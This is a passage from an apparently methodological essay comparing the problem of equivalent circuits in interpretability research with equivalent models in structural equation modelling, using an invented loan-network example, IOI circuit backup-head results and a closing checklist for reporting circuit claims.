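Pluralists can't assume that most rival circuits are harmless variants. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) addresses that possibility by measuring what its own circuits do, and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable. In the copying task discussed earlier, by contrast, circuits with different connections did much the same thing.

### Predicting, editing and certifying

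A small invented example shows how much the use matters. A bank's network decides on loans from three facts: whether the applicant's income is high, whether their job is steady and whether their postcode is in a wealthy area. The law forbids the use of postcodes. There are eight kinds of applicant, and a researcher has tested seven. Two explanations fit all the results:

- The job rule: approve if income is high and the job is steady.
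- The postcode rule: approve if income is high and either the job is steady or the postcode is wealthy.

| Income | Job | Postcode | Network | Job rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Either | Either | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| High | Steady | Either | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High | Unsteady | Poor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| High | Unsteady | Wealthy | Untested | Reject | Approve |

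For prediction, the choice between the rules matters only for the last kind of applicant. If such people never apply, the pragmatist is right that either rule will do. If they might, the researcher can run the network on an applicant of that kind and see which rule predicts the output. This is easy with eight kinds of input, but nobody can list every kind of text that a language model might receive. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, largely different circuits can give the same answers. A network has so many subsets of connections that some produce nearly equal outputs, and small differences don't change an answer that wins by a clear margin.

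Editing a network can expose a disagreement between two rules even on inputs the researcher has already tested. Suppose one component records whether the job is steady, and an engineer sets it to "unsteady" for an applicant with a high income, a steady job and a wealthy postcode. Before the edit, both rules correctly predicted approval. After it, the job rule predicts rejection and the postcode rule still predicts approval. A rule that correctly predicts the network's behaviour may therefore be wrong about the effect of an edit, although making the edit is a good way to test the two rules.

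How much detail an edit requires depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding the group of directions that related concepts share, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. Suppose two explanations assign politeness and formality to the same pair of directions, but in opposite order. An engineer who wants to increase both can use either explanation, but one who wants to change only formality needs to know which is right. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that edits can stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, so an edit that succeeds on the original wording doesn't show that the explanation behind it was right.

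Certification is the most demanding use. To certify that the network never uses postcodes, the bank has to rule out every explanation in which it does. The tested applicants include three pairs who differ only in postcode, and the network made the same decision for both applicants in each pair. These results don't rule out the postcode rule, which fits them as well as an explanation in which the network ignores postcodes.

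Finding a circuit that works without a forbidden feature doesn't show that the full network ignores the feature, because the network may still use it elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers who find one mechanism often can't tell whether it is sufficient or one of several that produce the behaviour together. In a comment on the OpenAI researcher's post, a critic argues that a perfect answer to any question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which the critic considers unattainable. Certification would therefore be the use for which full understanding is both most valuable and hardest to achieve.

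Sometimes a bank can avoid the problem by testing behaviour directly. Here it could change the postcode for every combination of income and job, which requires only the one missing test. This is much harder when the forbidden feature isn't a separate input, such as when the network can infer the postcode from other details of an application.

### Reporting what the surviving explanations share

Economists often have data that fit several answers, and they have developed a way to report what can still be concluded. A quantity is set-identified, or partially identified, if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single one. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop this approach from 1989 onwards. In the shopping example, the number of oranges is set-identified because it must be between one and four if the customer bought at least one of each fruit.

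The method also applies to the earlier mediation example with a hidden cause. The only constraint from the data is 0.99b + d = 0.396, where b is the effect of M on Y and d is the covariance due to the hidden cause. If the researcher assumes that neither b nor d is negative, b must be between 0 and 0.40. This range is less precise than a single estimate, but it doesn't require assuming that there is no hidden cause.

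For the loan network, suppose that 30% of future applicants have a high income and a steady job. Another 5% belong to the untested group, and 3% have a high income, an unsteady job and a poor postcode. The researcher can then report the following:

| | Job rule | Postcode rule | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants approved | None | None | None |
| All applicants approved | 30% | 35% | 30% to 35% |
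| Decisions that a different postcode would change | 0% | 8% | At most 8% |

The 8% includes both groups with high incomes and unsteady jobs, because under the postcode rule a change of postcode would reverse the decision for either group. The range of 30% to 35% may be enough for a bank planning its lending budget. But the report can't be used to certify that the network ignores postcodes, because the last row doesn't rule out values above zero.

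*Position* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific models in general, considering all the mechanisms that could have produced the same observations. If these mechanisms imply different answers to a question, even unlimited data of the same kind won't settle it. When the question is which variables matter most, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes two ways to summarize a set of equally good models. One gives upper and lower bounds for each variable's importance. The other keeps only the comparisons that hold in all the models. If one model ranks three variables A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the researcher reports that A matters most and leaves the order of B and C open.

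A range is meaningful only if all the explanations are answers to the same question. For example, it would be a mistake to combine the noising and denoising results for head 9.9 and report its importance as "between 0.294 and 2.575".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily. The paper also shows that, if at least one candidate explanation is correct on every question, asking more questions can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. In the loan example, testing the eighth kind of applicant would leave one rule, while testing only six kinds would leave four and testing only five would leave eight.

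These counts are possible because the example has only three yes-or-no inputs. In a language model, researchers know only the rival explanations they have found, so a range based on those may be too narrow. If 20 known circuits all exclude a component, researchers can accurately report that agreement, but an undiscovered circuit might include the component.

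## Safeguards and their counterparts for circuits

Social scientists have known about equivalent models for decades and have developed several safeguards. Some help researchers find or exclude rival explanations, while others only guard against models that fit by chance. Most have a counterpart in circuit research, but in a neural network a few serve no purpose and some are much harder to apply.

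### Listing equivalent models

Breckler recommended that authors make every effort to identify the equivalents of their model before publication and discuss whether each is plausible. He also asked editors and reviewers to watch for equivalents that authors had missed. Much of this work is mechanical, because replacing rules generate candidates from the diagram alone. In the model of class attendance, for example, he noted that a researcher can reverse any arrow into intentions without changing the fit. The links among attitudes, social norms and past attendance can also become arrows in either direction. In one resulting model, past attendance influences attitudes, norms, intentions and later attendance, which gives habit a much larger role than in the published version.

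No such rule exists for circuits. Whether two circuits are equivalent depends on the test, so a researcher has to run the network to find out. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues could check every candidate in their tiny networks. Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in GPT-2 by penalizing connections they had already used. A search like theirs can find rival circuits, but rivals may exist even if it finds none.

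Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test that can reveal a missing part of a circuit without a list of alternatives. The researcher removes the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left:

gap(K) = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|.

In a complete circuit, the gap is small for every K. In the earlier OR gate, heads A and B both detect repeated names, and either one is enough. Under zero ablation, a circuit with only A answers 100% of the sentences correctly, as the full model does. If the researcher then removes A from both, the circuit falls to 50%, but the model stays at 100% because it still has B. The 50-point gap shows that the model has another route, even though the researcher never examined B.

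A companion test, minimality, checks that every component of the circuit belongs there. For each component, the researcher looks for a set K of other components in the circuit such that removing the component makes a large difference after K has been removed. In the circuit with both heads, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so A passes with K = {B}. A component that contributes nothing to the task would fail because no such K exists.

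The IOI circuit has too many possible sets K to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets from a greedy search for the largest gap. The circuit did well on the random sets and the groups, but the greedy search found sets with large gaps, so the circuit was still missing something. SEM has no counterpart to this test because researchers can't remove a variable from the people in a study.

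### Naming rivals in advance

MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz recommended in 1992 that researchers specify alternative models before the analysis instead of modifying one model until it fits. McDonald and Ho (2002) agree, and suspect that researchers can too easily find a theoretical justification for a modification afterwards. If the alternatives imply different covariances, the data can help choose between them. If they are equivalent, the researcher knows before collecting data that the study needs a different design.

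Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a page in an online guide to grading claims about mechanisms, adapts this advice to neural networks. When several accounts fit the evidence, it asks researchers to state each account with its predictions, list the evidence for each, explain why the evidence doesn't distinguish them, and identify at least one experiment that would.

The guide's example is a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023 in a small transformer. The model's task is to supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The circuit might track which name belongs to which argument position, or it might copy whatever name stands at a fixed distance. According to the guide, the patching results fit both accounts. Prompts that list the names in a different order from the arguments would distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different outputs for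 such prompts.

An interpretability researcher can usually run such an experiment on the same network, whereas a psychologist may need a new study. But psychologists can more easily find rival models to test. Breckler could take his reversed model of attitudes and behaviour from self-perception theory. Interpretability researchers have far fewer established theories about how networks compute, so the rival models they name may be the ones that are easiest to imagine.

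### Testing what a diagram leaves out

Every missing arrow in a path diagram implies a prediction. For instance, the chain X → M → Y has no arrow directly from X to Y, so it predicts that X and Y are uncorrelated among cases with the same value of M. Researchers can test these predictions separately (local fit) or combine them in one statistic (global fit). Local tests are more informative because they show where a model fails.

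McDonald and Ho demonstrate how much a global statistic can hide. They took 14 published models and separated the measurement part, which connects questionnaire items to underlying traits, from the path part, which contains the arrows between traits. They compared the parts using the RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom (df):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (N × df)],

where N is the number of participants. It counts as zero if χ² is smaller than df, and researchers commonly regard values above 0.10 as poor. One of the studies had 461 participants:

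| | χ² | df | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 124.8 | 106 | 0.020 |
| Measurement part | 27.7 | 97 | 0 |
| Path part | 97.1 | 9 | 0.146 |

The complete model appears to fit very well only because 97 successful predictions about measurement dilute the failure of nine predictions about causes. Nine of the 14 path models had an RMSEA above 0.10, compared with two of the complete models.

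A circuit's average faithfulness is also a global statistic. Path patching lets researchers run local tests, each of which checks a single claim about how components are connected. For example, if component A affects the output only through component B, then patching A while holding B at its clean value should not change the output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report related evidence for the IOI circuit. In the published account, the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads help by passing information to the S-inhibition heads, so their effects should shrink when an S-inhibition head is missing. The effects shrank in all 36 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.503. This supports the proposed connection but doesn't rule out others.

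Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, was an early attempt to test all of a hypothesis's claims together. The researcher specifies which differences between inputs each component should ignore, then replaces each activation with one from another input that differs only in those respects. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should remain. For example, the hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the first "John" would fail, because reversing only the name signal halved the logit difference.

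However, two different hypotheses can both pass scrubbing. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no replacements, so, like the mediation model, it can't fail the test.

Shi and colleagues added formal hypothesis tests in 2024. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are equally likely to get the higher score on a randomly chosen input. If the circuit did worse on 65 inputs out of 100, the test would reject that hypothesis, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Another test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits of the same size. Circuits that programmers had built into a network did well on the tests, while those that researchers had found in trained models met the tests' criteria to varying degrees.

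Like the chi-square test in SEM, the first of these tests will, with enough data, reject a circuit for a difference that is consistent but too small to matter. More fundamentally, no test of a model's implied independencies can distinguish between equivalent models.

### Are the backup heads really backups?

To choose among equivalent models, researchers need a design for which the models predict different results. In psychology, this often means randomly assigning the treatment. In a network, one of the most useful designs is group ablation, in which a researcher removes some components to see how the importance of others changes.

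The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a good test case. Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads because each had a direct effect above a 2% threshold after they ablated the three name movers. The label "backup" suggests that the heads are redundant with the name movers and take over when those are missing. But a head could also pass the threshold if it made the same contribution all along. The two accounts predict different results:

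- If a head is redundant with the name movers, its effect should grow once they are ablated.
- If it works independently of them, its effect should stay the same.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on their 1,000 sentence pairs with unrelated names. For head 10.2, the comparison works as follows:

1. Ablate head 10.2 in the intact model. The logit difference falls by 0.05.
2. Ablate the three name movers and record the logit difference.
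3. Ablate the name movers and head 10.2 together. The logit difference is 0.31 lower than in step 2.
4. Subtract the first effect from the second: 0.31 − 0.05 = 0.26.

This difference is the cross-interaction between head 10.2 and the name movers. They report the following changes for seven of the eight heads:

| Head | Change in effect once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) |
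| 10.2 | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| 10.6 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | +0.07 |
| 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 | At most 0.02 in either direction |

Head 10.2 behaves as a backup should, but heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 don't, even though they are among the four that Wang and colleagues described as most similar to name movers. Two heads can therefore do the same kind of work without either replacing the other. Head 11.2 harms performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed, so it fits neither account neatly.

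Scores for single heads would have been misleading here. The three unchanged heads have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which could suggest redundancy, while head 10.2's interaction is only −0.07.

The three unchanged heads also serve as a control. If ablating the name movers had made the output more sensitive to every head, the effects of these three should have grown too. But the experiment doesn't show whether head 10.2 writes more of the right name to the output or other heads stop cancelling what it writes.

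These results may be compatible with *Conditional Co-Ablation*, though they seem to conflict with its finding that a score based on growth ranked the eight known backups above other heads 94% of the time. A head whose effect grows only slightly can still rank highly if most other heads' effects grow even less. The two experiments also measured growth differently.

The sign of a cross-interaction also needs careful interpretation, because opposite signs can reflect the same kind of effect. Ablating head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, roughly halves the harm done by the two negative name movers, from −1.25 to −0.62 for head 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for head 11.10. These cross-interactions are positive, whereas those between S-inhibition heads and induction heads are negative. In both cases, ablating the S-inhibition head reduces the other head's influence, but the signs differ because induction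 heads help with the task and negative name movers hurt it.

Group ablation is hard to apply without knowing in advance which heads to remove together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues knew which three to remove because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. Otherwise, they would have had 487,344 possible groups of three to choose from.

### Sensitivity to hidden causes

When a design can't exclude a hidden cause, social scientists can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. In 2010 Imai, Keele and Tingley developed such a sensitivity analysis for mediation. Randomizing X can't exclude a hidden cause of both the mediator M and the outcome Y. In their analysis, this cause appears as a correlation, ρ, between the errors of M and Y. Researchers can't estimate ρ from the data, so they try different values and recalculate the indirect effect for each.

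In the earlier numerical example, the indirect effect was 0.04 on the assumption that ρ is zero. Other values give:

| ρ | Effect of M on Y | Indirect effect of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 | −0.033 |

The indirect effect is zero at ρ = 0.59 and changes sign beyond it. Sampling error aside, confidence that the effect is positive therefore depends on whether such strong confounding is plausible.

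A network has no hidden causes of this kind, so the analysis no longer serves its original purpose, but its logic is still useful for choices that affect a circuit's score. For instance, the IOI circuit's shortfall was about three times as large under one ablation method as under another, so a claim that depends on the smaller number is sensitive to the method.

The analogy is limited because ablation methods don't lie on a single scale like ρ. A researcher can try zeros, averages and values from other inputs, but can't calculate how extreme a method would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The reporting of fit in SEM is a closer parallel. *Evaluating the Use of Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modelling with Reflective Measurement* (Zhang, Dawson and Kline, 2021) recommends reporting a range of fit indices, so that researchers don't present only those that favour their model. Reporting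 faithfulness under several ablation methods serves the same purpose.

### Testing on new data

Many SEM researchers modify a model when it fits poorly, often with software that suggests which arrows to add. Breckler describes a study whose original model had 80 free parameters and to which the researchers added 37 correlations between measurement errors before it passed. He advised researchers to split their sample in advance, develop the model on one part and test it on the other. Of the 28 articles in his review that modified a model, only two tested the result on separate data.

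Splitting the sample only partly solves the problem. MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz drew repeated samples from two large data sets and found that the modifications could differ greatly from sample to sample and cross-validation could give erratic results. Zhang and colleagues consider agreement between two halves of one sample weak evidence, and prefer new data that other researchers have collected elsewhere. Neither kind of replication can distinguish equivalent models.

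Circuit searches need this safeguard at least as much. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so a search may find a set that works well by chance on the sentences it used. Testing the circuit on held-out prompts from the same template is like splitting a sample. New templates are a harder test, since circuits for different templates of the same task can share almost no connections.

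New prompts are much easier to generate than new participants are to recruit, so circuit studies have little excuse for small samples. Deciding what the prompts should represent is harder. A psychologist can try to sample randomly from a population of people, but there is no list of all the ways to phrase an IOI sentence to sample from.

Breckler also recommended publishing the correlations or covariances, so that other researchers could fit rival models to them. The closest equivalent for a circuit would be to publish the prompts, the code and the output for each sentence. Another team could then test a rival circuit under the same conditions.

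### Penalties for flexible models

Some models fit well because they can fit almost any data. Penalizing each free parameter, as AIC and BIC do, doesn't fully correct for this. Preacher (2006) compares two path models with five free parameters each and shows that one fits data clearly better than the other, including data from processes it doesn't describe. He calls a model's general ability to fit data its fitting propensity. A researcher can estimate it by generating many random correlation matrices and recording how often the model fits them well.

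Equivalent models fit every correlation matrix equally well, so they have the same fitting propensity. The measure helps only with models that make different predictions, where it can show that a good fit was almost inevitable.

Sutter and colleagues in effect applied this idea to alignment maps when they fitted the maps to networks with random weights. For circuits, researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights, or compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, as Shi and colleagues did. Circuit research has no agreed way to turn such comparisons into a penalty. The number of connections in a circuit is a poor substitute because it does not reflect how many alternatives the search considered.

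Researchers can also check whether a method is too permissive by trying it where the answer is known. SEM researchers generate artificial data from a chosen model and check whether a search recovers that model. In circuit research, the usual test cases are transformers compiled from programs. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions in most of these transformers, so they are rarely a test of whether a search can handle components that substitute for one another.

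The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules are a more demanding control. The IOI circuit is the most common benchmark in a realistic model, but its labels are less certain than a compiled program's. If three of the backup heads aren't redundant with the name movers, a method that doesn't list them as redundant may be right even though the benchmark counts this as an error.

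### Whether researchers follow the advice

The history of SEM suggests that publishing good advice is not enough. Breckler made recommendations in 1990, and MacCallum and colleagues offered more in their 1993 survey. Yet McDonald and Ho found that only 4 of 41 studies from 1995 to 1997 acknowledged equivalent models, and Henley and colleagues still described equivalent models as a cause for concern in 2006.

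Zhang and colleagues examined more recent practice in 144 articles from 12 leading management journals, published between 2011 and 2016:

| What the article reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Chi-square | Over 90% |
| A reason for using SEM | 42% |
| Whether the data met the method's distributional assumptions | 18% |
| Local fit | 17% |
| RMSEA with a confidence interval | 7% |
| Statistical power | 2% |

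Only three of the studies were experimental or quasi-experimental, and 130 used data from a single point in time. Zhang and colleagues add that replication is extraordinarily rare in SEM. They didn't record whether authors discussed equivalent models, because the issue doesn't apply to every study. Their review therefore doesn't show whether researchers had adopted Breckler's main recommendation. It also covers only models with latent variables, in one field.

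Researchers had plenty of guidelines, so a lack of them can't explain these figures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some researchers feel pressure to use complicated methods without enough training, and that many believe a study has to end with a model that fits. They argue that ending with no model is acceptable. It should also be acceptable for a circuit study to end without a circuit. If every candidate fails a completeness test or changes with the template, that is a finding about the network.

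Software may also influence what researchers report. SEM programs usually print chi-square and other global statistics automatically, and most articles include at least some of them. If circuit-search programs reported results for several ablation methods and for held-out prompts by default, that might change practice more than another list of recommendations would.

### A checklist for circuit claims

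Each safeguard below can rule out a particular kind of rival model, but none can rule out a rival that would give the same result in the experiment.

| What to report | Rival it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The prompts, metric and ablation method, and whether the circuit is supposed to be sufficient for the behaviour or to be what the network relies on | An apparent rival that answers a different question |
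| Faithfulness under at least two ablation methods, with the variation across sentences | A circuit that works only because the ablated components still supply useful values |
| Both noising and denoising effects | A circuit without the components that matter in only one of the two settings |
| A completeness test that includes groups of components | A circuit that lacks a backup or parallel route |
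| A minimality test | A smaller circuit that works equally well |
| Results on held-out prompts and new templates | A circuit that is specific to the original sentences |
| The same search on a network with random weights | The explanation that the method would find a circuit in any network |
| At least one named rival interpretation, and an experiment for which it predicts a different result | That interpretation |
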